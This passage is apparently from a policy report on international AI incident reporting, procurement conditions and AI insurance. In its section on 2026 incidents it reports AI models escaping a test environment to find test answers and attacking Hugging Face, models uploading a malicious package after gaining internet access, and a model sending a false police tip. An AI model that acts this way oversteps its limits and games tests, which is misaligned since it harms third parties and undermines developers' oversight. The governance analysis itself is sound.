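Neither the Forbes article nor the Free Press Journal identifies who would receive the reports. The compact would have no central regulator, so a company would presumably report to its own government, which would pass the information to the exchange. Not all existing laws provide for that second step. California's SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The EU's AI Act does allow sharing with countries outside the EU that sign confidentiality agreements (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

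### Deadlines in current law

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for first report | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Concluding that an incident happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
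| EU AI Act and code of practice | Learning that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| China's generative AI measures | Discovering illegal content or misuse | "Promptly" | Competent authorities | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | August 2023 |
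| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Discovering a serious incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators | Cyberspace regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's authority and the police | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and related laws | November 2025 |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic* (2025) gives SB 53's start date. New York's deadline and penalties come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), respectively. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the report goes to the police or another suitable authority. In New York the developer must also send the ordinary report, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act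 for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states require every frontier developer to report, but only those above the revenue threshold face the penalties in the table.

New York is the only one of these jurisdictions with a 72-hour deadline for AI incidents, and its law does not take effect until next month. Its wording is also stricter than California's, because the 72 hours start as soon as developers have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if they have not yet concluded that one did.

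SB 53 requires companies to report stolen weights and losses of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, a condition the Forbes article omits. New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) contains the same condition. In either state, a developer would therefore not have to report a theft alone, even if thieves copied the weights of the most capable model. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines these incidents more broadly and includes thefts of weights that damage property, but that definition does not govern the company's duty to report.

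An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a "safety incident" as one that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. The final act kept the 72-hour deadline but adopted California's narrower definition. New York's regulator will therefore receive reports sooner than California's, though both will receive very few.

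Europe's code of practice sets different deadlines for different harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code also allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, and ten days for deaths. Companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, can comply in other ways, but the act still requires them to report "without undue delay". A 72-hour rule would be stricter than the code for stolen weights and slightly looser for infrastructure.

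After the first report, the code requires companies to send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The EU has separate deadlines for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which the European Commission's draft guidelines (2025) distinguish from the duties on general-purpose models. In California and New York, the first report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Companies there may amend the report later but do not have to.

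China's rules on AI services don't set a precise deadline for reporting incidents. According to Future of Life Institute's summary, the 2023 measures require "prompt" reports of illegal content and misuse, and a parallel rule on deepfakes requires "timely" ones. The theft of a model would more naturally fall under the general cybersecurity rules in the table, which are far stricter than the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal. A Chinese company that had to report a serious hack within four hours would not benefit from a 72-hour limit, though its government might benefit from receiving other countries' reports.

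### Is 72 hours normal elsewhere?

The Forbes article is partly right that a 72-hour window would match rules in aviation, nuclear power and public health. It also says those industries did not wait for international treaties.

| Field | Rule | First report |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EU occurrence-reporting regulation | 72 hours for staff, then 72 hours for their organisation |
| Aviation | EU rules on accidents and serious incidents | Without delay |
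| Nuclear power | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | "Forthwith" |
| Nuclear power | American rules for power plants | One hour for a declared emergency, four or eight hours for many lesser events |
| Public health | International Health Regulations | 48 hours to assess an event, then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Data protection | EU's General Data Protection Regulation | 72 hours |
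| Cybersecurity | EU's NIS2 directive | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Cybersecurity | American law on critical infrastructure (2022) | 72 hours, once the implementing rules apply |

Aviation also has a 72-hour deadline for reporting occurrences that could endanger safety but have not caused an accident. An employee has 72 hours to tell the employer, who then has another 72 to tell the national authority, so the authority may not find out for six days. Crashes and serious near-collisions must be reported to investigators without delay.

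The rules for nuclear power do not match the 72-hour deadline at all. Governments wrote the early-notification convention in 1986, within months of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded at 1:23 in the morning on 26 April, and Soviet television first mentioned an accident at about nine in the evening on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. That delay of roughly 68 hours helped to bring about the convention, yet it would have met a 72-hour deadline.

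The public health rules do add up to 72 hours, but they bind governments, and the first 48 hours are for deciding whether an event is serious enough to report. This is a useful model for the exchange. A company could report quickly to its own government, which could then take a day or two to decide whether other countries need to know.

The nuclear convention is a treaty, the health regulations are a binding international agreement, and civil aviation has had a global treaty since 1944. The history of these agreements is better evidence for common international duties than for the idea that countries can do without such duties.

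Data protection and cybersecurity are much closer comparisons, although the article does not mention them. A company that suspects a data breach must reconstruct events from computer records while an intruder may still be in its systems, and an AI developer would often be in the same position. The European rules allow the first account to be incomplete. Seventy-two hours is a reasonable deadline for a first substantial report on an AI incident too, provided somebody sends a brief warning much sooner when people outside the company are in danger.

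### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face has the fullest public timeline. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had switched off the usual filters to test its models' hacking ability, and the models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment and look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own.

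If OpenAI first learned of the attack from that announcement, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 19 July. The deadline would have brought OpenAI's disclosure forward by two days at most, and only if the company had not already told officials privately. Under California's 15-day rule, it would have had until 31 July.

The definition of an incident matters much more here than the deadline. Three of the four categories in the state laws require actual harm, such as injury, mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the event shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think it is debatable whether the models used deception, because the models may simply have used every available means of finishing the task.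 They consider the last condition the hardest to meet, and California has since said the attack did not qualify. The Strategic Foresight Group's list would cover it as a harmful autonomous cyberattack.

A duty to report would also have revealed facts that a voluntary announcement can omit. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders could not answer in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A two-line notice under state law would not have answered these questions either.

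Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

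A disclosure date alone cannot show whether a company reported late, because the reporting period would start when its staff understood what had happened. State law might not have required a report at all. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so the law's deception category would probably not apply. The other categories would cover a break-in without injury only if it caused enormous losses. The group's definition would have covered the break-ins that caused harm, and probably the others too, as behaviour outside intended limits.

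A better argument for the exchange is that one developer's report may prompt others to check their own records. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and the others followed within two months, perhaps because OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitors to check. If so, a confidential alert through the exchange could have had the same effect earlier, and in countries whose developers were not following American news.

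In July, during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic described its models' unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

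A 72-hour rule would almost certainly have changed nothing. Haiku models are Anthropic's small models, so this one probably took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train and would fall outside the compact. A tip in a spam folder is also unlikely to count as a critical safety incident, though it could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. It is the kind of near miss that the exchange is supposed to collect.

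### When nobody notices

The Philadelphia case shows the main limit of any deadline that starts at discovery, which is that it doesn't cover the time before discovery. Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice an incident. With a 15-day deadline, the authorities may not hear about it until 75 days after the event. A 72-hour deadline cuts that to 63 days, or 16% less. If the company instead noticed the incident within a week, the authorities would hear within 22 days even under the 15-day deadline.

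A strict deadline can discourage a company from looking for incidents, because it does not have to report those it does not find. Participants in a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts in London thought that AI incidents mostly come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of the meeting, recommends continuous monitoring, outside audits and better protection for whistleblowers.

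Victims are another source of information about incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let members of the public report incidents, but officials only have to review reports from developers. The EU code goes further by requiring companies to watch news reports and incident databases and to give outsiders a clear way to contact them.

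The exchange could copy a WHO procedure. When the WHO receives an unofficial report, it can ask the government involved to confirm it, and the government should reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China provided information on 3 January, which was later than the rules required, but it could not easily ignore a direct question. If Hugging Face had not known whose agent had attacked it, its government could have asked every member country with a frontier developer the same kind of question.

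Regulators could also require each report to give the dates of the incident, its discovery and the first notice to anyone outside the company. They could then see which companies are slow to notice problems and which are slow to report them.

### Too many reports

A broad definition of a serious incident catches early warnings but also many minor incidents. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and step outside their intended limits in one task out of 100,000. If every case counted, the company would have to send the authorities 100 reports a day, and officials could miss the one describing the next Hugging Face attack.

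The experts in London discussed a graduated system, in which companies must report severe incidents and can report near misses voluntarily. It is difficult to identify a severe incident before it has done severe damage. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose criteria for which incidents governments should raise with one another. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the framework, explains that officials first check whether AI caused the event and whether it falls outside the framework's scope, as military uses do. They then escalate at once if the case involves stolen model weights, a developer's loss of control over its AI, or help with weapons of mass destruction. They do not wait for confirmed harm in these cases, because there may be little time to intervene.

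Reporting within 72 hours would work well for stolen weights, because a theft is a fairly definite event and other governments could use an early warning to look for the copies. "Loss of control" is harder to recognise in the first hours. OpenAI's engineers might have seen only a model that had found a route to the internet.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) uses a different trigger. Before deploying a model, its developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is acceptably safe. The developer would then have to tell the government within 24 hours about any event that weakened a claim in the case. If it had claimed that the model could not leave a closed network, it would have to report an escape without first deciding whether the escape involved deception or risked catastrophe. But a developer could write claims too vague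 for any event to contradict, so somebody would have to review the case beforehand. The developer would also need to write the case before internal tests, or the rule would not cover incidents during those tests, such as the Hugging Face attack.

### Secrets shared with rivals

An incident report may describe an unrepaired flaw or a trick that still gets past a model's biological safeguards. Sending the report to eight governments raises the chance of a leak, and some of those governments run their own hacking programmes. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to tell the government about software flaws within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. American companies would therefore be reluctant to share "vulnerability discoveries" in an exchange that includes China, and Chinese companies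 have equally good reasons to distrust American intelligence agencies.

Staged reports would reduce the danger. The first notice could give the type of incident, its time and whether it was ongoing, with no technical detail. The affected company would get the details immediately so that it could defend itself, and the exchange would receive them after the repair. Arnold and Llerena also favour a short first notice when a full report would distract engineers from stopping the incident. They would allow more time for events that need no urgent response.

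Confidential channels are easier to promise within one country. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws. Both will publish only anonymised, combined information each year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. With so few frontier developers, readers may still guess which company an anonymous case involves. Too much secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to help. They worked out many of the important questions about the Hugging Face attack by discussing it in public.

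### Why a company might stay silent

A company that reports an incident may also be giving evidence to people who will sue it, so it may weigh that risk against the penalty for not reporting. If regulators have a one-in-five chance of discovering an unreported incident, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Under the EU's rules, a company with a worldwide turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million, so the same chance of discovery would give it a much stronger reason to report.

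Larger fines help only with incidents that the law clearly covers. Whether people report near misses depends more on what happens to them when they do. The European Commission considers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice. Under the NIS2 directive, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability. SB 53 protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

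Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the developer that looks hardest for problems does not appear to be the most dangerous. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions.

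Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The exchange could offer AI developers similar protection for reporting near misses while keeping the 72-hour duty for serious incidents, but it would need a host that governments and companies both trust and that does not regulate the companies.

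## What countries that buy AI can demand

Duties to test models and report incidents fall mainly on developers, and most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. The Strategic Foresight Group therefore proposes demand-side governance, in which these countries set conditions for buying AI that developers must meet to win their business.

Strategic Foresight Group's summary lists risk assessments, certification, procurement rules, insurance obligations and infrastructure safeguards as possible requirements. ICT4Peace's launch notice adds investment and energy. At the launch, according to the ICT4Peace Foundation, a panel also discussed using minerals to bargain for fair deals and to keep dangerous models out. The conditions in this table are illustrations:

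| Lever | Possible condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | No government contract without outside safety tests | Covers only what the government buys |
| Certification | An approved body must check AI used in hospitals or power grids | Few countries have enough expert certifiers |
| Market access | No sales to anyone without a test report | The developer may leave |
| Insurance duty | The supplier must carry cover for serious harm | Insurers may not sell it |
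| Energy and sites | Data centres must declare large training runs | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Investment | State funds back only developers that protect their weights | Developers have other investors |
| Minerals | Export licences depend on access to AI or on safety promises | Mines sell to refiners, not to AI developers |

A country that hosts large data centres is closest to the training itself, but the Gulf states, which have the most ambitious plans, still depend on American chips and on the companies that run the sites. Minerals give a country less precise leverage. ORF Global (2026), part of an Indian think tank, counts them among the strengths of the Global South. China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 won concessions from Washington, but China also refines most of the world's supply, and a country that only mines the ore has much less power.

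### One ministry's purchase

Suppose the health ministry of a middle-income country wants an AI service to answer nurses' questions in 2,000 clinics. It could proceed like this:

1. **Set the conditions.** The ministry publishes its safety requirements before inviting bids, so that no supplier can claim it changed the rules later.
2. **Request evidence.** Each bidder supplies outside test reports for the exact version on offer, with the safeguards on and off. It also lists its serious incidents and how long it took to notice each one.
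3. **Check the evidence.** The ministry cannot repeat a biological weapons test, so it relies on a certifier or a foreign testing institute. It can run a cheaper test itself, to see whether the filters work in local languages.
4. **Write the contract.** The supplier must report serious incidents within 72 hours, give notice before changing the model and carry insurance.
5. **Start small.** Fifty clinics use the service for three months while the ministry keeps a record of its errors.
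6. **Use the remedy.** If a bidder refuses to provide the evidence, the ministry rejects the bid. If the supplier stops cooperating after signing, the ministry withholds payment, suspends the service and finally ends the contract.

The last step works only if the clinics have something else to use. The ministry therefore needs a second supplier, or a simpler system it can run itself, before it threatens to cancel.

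A supplier's own government may also interrupt the service. An American order barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off every customer to comply. The models went offline on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review clauses on export controls, suspension, termination and force majeure. A force majeure clause excuses a party from performing when events beyond its control prevent it from doing so. If that clause is badly written, the ministry could lose the service and have no claim against the supplier.

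### Access before safety

Many of the governments that would have to use these levers have other priorities. According to a mid-2026 ORF Global article, the United States and Europe emphasise frontier safety and security, while governments in the Global South press for access to models and computing power, control over data, and rules that serve development. The June order made access more urgent for them. India had joined the small group of countries with access to Mythos only in late May.

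The Strategic Foresight Group and the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, both want governments to converge on AI governance. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) focuses on governance that supports sustainable development, while the Strategic Foresight Group focuses on preventing catastrophes.

Civil society groups have a different complaint. In February, organisations including Research ICT Africa, Data Privacy Brasil and the Latin American group Derechos Digitales held a roundtable in New Delhi. Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) summarise the discussion in *AI Governance from the South*. They argue that the emphasis on "AI safety" limits governance to technical and often speculative risks and neglects existing inequalities. They want "baselines" for working conditions, the environment, public accountability and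 a fair share of the value AI creates.

They also argue that a state loses some of its ability to attach conditions to what it buys when it depends on a few foreign companies for its digital infrastructure. This counts directly against demand-side governance, since the countries with the most reason to set conditions may be the least able to enforce them.

These groups and their governments do not always want the same thing. A ministry may welcome an American company's new data centre as access to AI, while the groups see it as deeper dependence. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society organisation, came away from the Delhi summit uneasy about the host government's "visible cosiness" with AI companies whose investment it wanted.

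*Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety*, a 2026 report from Geneva's Graduate Institute, finds that Latin America faces political uncertainty, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology firms. It therefore considers binding regional agreements unlikely and expects cooperation to be easiest on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risks. These areas fit the compact's incident exchange better than its ban on dangerous systems.

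Some in the Global South see safety rules as a source of strength. Dataquest's *87% of AI Models Come From Two Countries*, an article in the Indian trade press, argues that they "create negotiating power" because they let countries demand systems suited to their own populations. The argument is most plausible for conditions that improve access as well as safety, such as tests in local languages, training for local testers and notice before a supplier cuts off a service. In Jiang's interview, Waslekar recommended combining risk measures with development demands. A ministry that asked only for proof that a model cannot help make a pathogen would use up goodwill on a danger that its voters may not recognise.

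### How much is a market worth?

India is OpenAI's second-largest market, with about 100 million ChatGPT users. But ORF Global warns that a large number of users doesn't necessarily bring market power, because companies still earn more per user in North America and Europe. A developer deciding whether to leave a country would consider the profit it would lose, and many Indian users may pay little or nothing.

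Countries could demand more if they bought together. Suppose a developer has to spend $30 million to meet a safety condition, and each of six countries would bring it $10 million in profit over the life of a model. No single country could make the developer comply. If all six accept the same evidence, the developer spends $30 million to earn $60 million. If each requires separate tests, it would have to spend $180 million, so it would leave all six. Common standards therefore matter even more to small buyers than to large ones.

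Speakers on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* have already called for such coalitions. They wanted emerging economies to form cross-border procurement networks and share performance benchmarks. But these countries also compete for the same data centres and investors, and each can gain by offering easier terms than its neighbours. India and Brazil signed a joint agreement at the Delhi summit, yet 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* points out that they approach AI governance very differently, with Brazil wanting regulation based on rights and clearer obligations. CircleID's *AI*, a commentary on the summit, complains that the Global South excels in rhetoric but avoids collective action.

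### What the ozone treaty did

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the strongest precedent for changing other countries' behaviour through trade. Members had to ban imports of those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later imports of products that contained them, such as fridges and air conditioners. They also stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries. A country that stayed out lost customers and supplies, and its losses grew with every new member. South Korea at first expanded production but joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports, and every UN member state now belongs.

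The compact could borrow two other features of the treaty. The treaty let members trade with an outsider that demonstrably followed its rules. Likewise, an American developer could sell to the compact's members if it met their conditions, even if the United States never signed. The treaty's richer members also set up a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals. A similar fund for testers and computing power would give countries that put access first a reason to join the compact.

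The main difference is who depended on whom. The United States and western Europe, which made much of the world's supply of the chemicals, backed the treaty from the start, so outsiders risked losing valuable trade. The compact might begin without the United States, in which case its members would be threatening to cut themselves off from the best models.

Enforcement would also be harder, because a model arrives over the internet and customs officers can't inspect it as they would a fridge. The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. They decided this was impractical because the finished product gave no reliable sign of how it was made. A buyer has the same difficulty checking a developer's promise that it trained a model carefully and kept the weights secure.

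### How Europe's rules travel

The EU is the best current example of a buyer setting conditions, since most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". Companies may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to make several versions of a product, and other governments may copy the EU's laws.

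Whether the first route works for AI depends on what the rule covers. A developer can put a warning label on its chatbot in Europe and leave it off elsewhere. But it usually trains a frontier model only once, so a safety improvement made during training reaches every customer. Once a company has produced test results for Brussels, a health ministry elsewhere could ask for the same reports at almost no cost to the supplier, though the supplier might insist on keeping parts of them secret.

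The EU's requirements closely match the group's concerns. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, as well as threats to fundamental rights. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the European Commission has been able to test models, even before their release, since enforcement began in August.

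In October the Arabic news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission had sent the requests in late August. The requests do not imply that any company broke the law, nor do the replies show that any became safer. But few other buyers could have got so many replies within weeks.

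### When developers complied or stayed away

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on whether rules lead companies to delay or withhold models. It examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11% of the models (about 41) arrived late or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK (Figueiredo, 2026). Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but warned that enforcement might change this.

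Almost nine in ten models therefore reached a market with strict rules on time. This should partly reassure countries that fear being cut off, but the EU is a much richer market than Brazil or South Africa. The count also gives a minor model the same weight as a company's best one.

Some cases are less reassuring. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. In 2026 Apple launched a new AI version of Siri, but not on phones in the EU or China. Apple has not fully explained the European decision, but an analyst quoted in ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* thinks closed parts of its system conflict with EU rules. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. If the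 policymakers are right, some delays are a bargaining tactic, and giving in would encourage more.

Smaller markets have won changes too. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. X tightened the controls, and both countries had restored access by early February. The harm was visible, and the company could fix it by changing a feature. A buyer would find it much harder to notice or prove that a model could help with a biological weapon.

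The clearest case involving an extreme risk is the US government's treatment of Anthropic. The government worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Before the government lifted export controls on the model, Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

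Conditions on access can therefore change what a frontier developer does within weeks. But Washington could stop the company's service worldwide, while an importing country can refuse only its own purchases. Even the EU had to wait for Mythos 5, which its cybersecurity agency got three months after Anthropic's selected partners did, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports.

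### Retaliation, downloads and closed laboratories

A country that sets conditions on a supplier may also have to deal with the supplier's government. The EU fined Google almost $1 billion in July under its competition rules for large platforms, and President Trump responded by threatening "substantial tariffs", according to the Russian article *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026). The EU still began enforcing the AI Act the next month. A smaller exporter might have backed down. In 2025 the United States imposed a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing Brazil's treatment of American social media companies among its reasons.

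Buyers could try to play American and Chinese suppliers against each other, but this may become harder. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* cites reports that China's commerce ministry has discussed limiting exports of the country's best models.

Open-weight models give buyers a better alternative, because a ministry can reject an expensive or unreliable supplier and run a downloaded model itself. ORF Global counts the appeal of these models as part of the Global South's leverage. The models also undermine safety conditions, because a criminal in the same country can download one without buying anything. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later.

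Governments still have some control through hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most users would need a data centre to run it. A country could require its data centres to check who runs such models and for what purpose. Such checks would not work for small models, such as the six that DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025, or for users who rent computers abroad.

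A purchase has even less bearing on dangers inside a laboratory. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, no foreign ministry had bought them, and better terms for a clinic's chatbot would have made no difference. A buyer would have to set conditions for the whole company, for example by refusing to deal with any developer that lacks outside monitoring of its internal tests. European law may already reach this far. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models a company never releases. By early August, the EU was also in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' cyber incidents, according to a Reuters report cited in *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google*. Most buyers could not expect that much, and checking a company's answers would still require access to its laboratory.

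### Insuring against AI

The compact's fourth pillar, the Multilateral AI Risk Insurance Facility, would give developers a financial reason to be careful. In a passage that Founding Fuel quotes, the group expects insurers to "require rigorous safety standards before underwriting high-risk systems". Countries could then make insurance a condition of sale.

An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost, and adds a margin. Suppose two developers each want $100 million of cover. One has a 2% chance of a full claim each year and the other, which has better safeguards, has a 1% chance. With a 30% margin, they pay

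0.02 × $100 million × 1.3 = $2.6 million

0.01 × $100 million × 1.3 = $1.3 million

The safer company saves $1.3 million a year. That could pay for some extra testing, but it would hardly influence a developer with billions in revenue. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter much more, provided the developer could not sell without insurance.

Insurers struggle to price extreme risks, partly because they have no record of past losses. As with safeguard tests, a clean record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. After ten years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance could still be as high as 26%, since even at that rate there is about a 5% chance of ten clean years (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The expected loss on $1 billion of cover could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $260 million a year.

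AI losses may also come all at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim, can expect about ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will rarely get more than 20, so $200 million is usually enough to cover them. But if all the customers use the same model, and its failures hit all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year either way, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt the company.

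The largest losses would exceed any insurer's capital. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world more than $12 trillion in lost output by 2024. That is many times the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. An engineered pandemic could be worse, and if people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no survivors to compensate.

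Insurers have been withdrawing from much more ordinary AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. In 2025 OpenAI could not buy enough insurance to cover its possible legal costs, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Econofact, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. If the health ministry required insurance, only the richest suppliers might be able to bid.

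Supporters of AI insurance see the retreat as a reason to build a better market. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should reward companies that manage risks well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points to start-ups and specialist insurers that are filling the gaps. Trout now works for one such company, but did the research earlier and without its funding. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is less optimistic, because AI agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability. Insurers could still improve safety where accidents are frequent enough to learn from, such as when agents delete data or make unauthorised payments. Some of the same precautions, including access limits and monitoring, would also help against larger dangers.

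AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for losses too large for ordinary insurance. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The money is available even if the losses would have bankrupted an insurer, and investors would demand higher interest from a developer they thought reckless. The bonds would need a clear trigger. An earthquake bond can use measured shaking, but people may argue for months about whether an AI system caused a cyberattack.

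Governments can cover part of what private investors will not. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* uses the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, as its model. Each large reactor has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount, and Congress decides how to handle further losses. Since every operator would help pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care about safety elsewhere in the industry.

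A similar pool for AI would have few contributors. If five frontier developers each promised $5 billion, the pool would hold $25 billion, a quarter of the $100 billion loss used to define a catastrophe in the expert survey. Member states would have to cover the rest. States have done something similar for nuclear accidents. Under one convention, members including the United States, India, Japan and the UAE contribute to a common compensation fund when damage exceeds a set amount.

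A public guarantee can also make developers less careful, because taxpayers bear the worst losses. Governments could limit this by charging each developer a fee that rises with the danger of its models, but officials would have to estimate the same risks that private insurers cannot price. A cruder fee might work better, with a discount for developers that protect their model weights, report near misses and let outsiders test their models.
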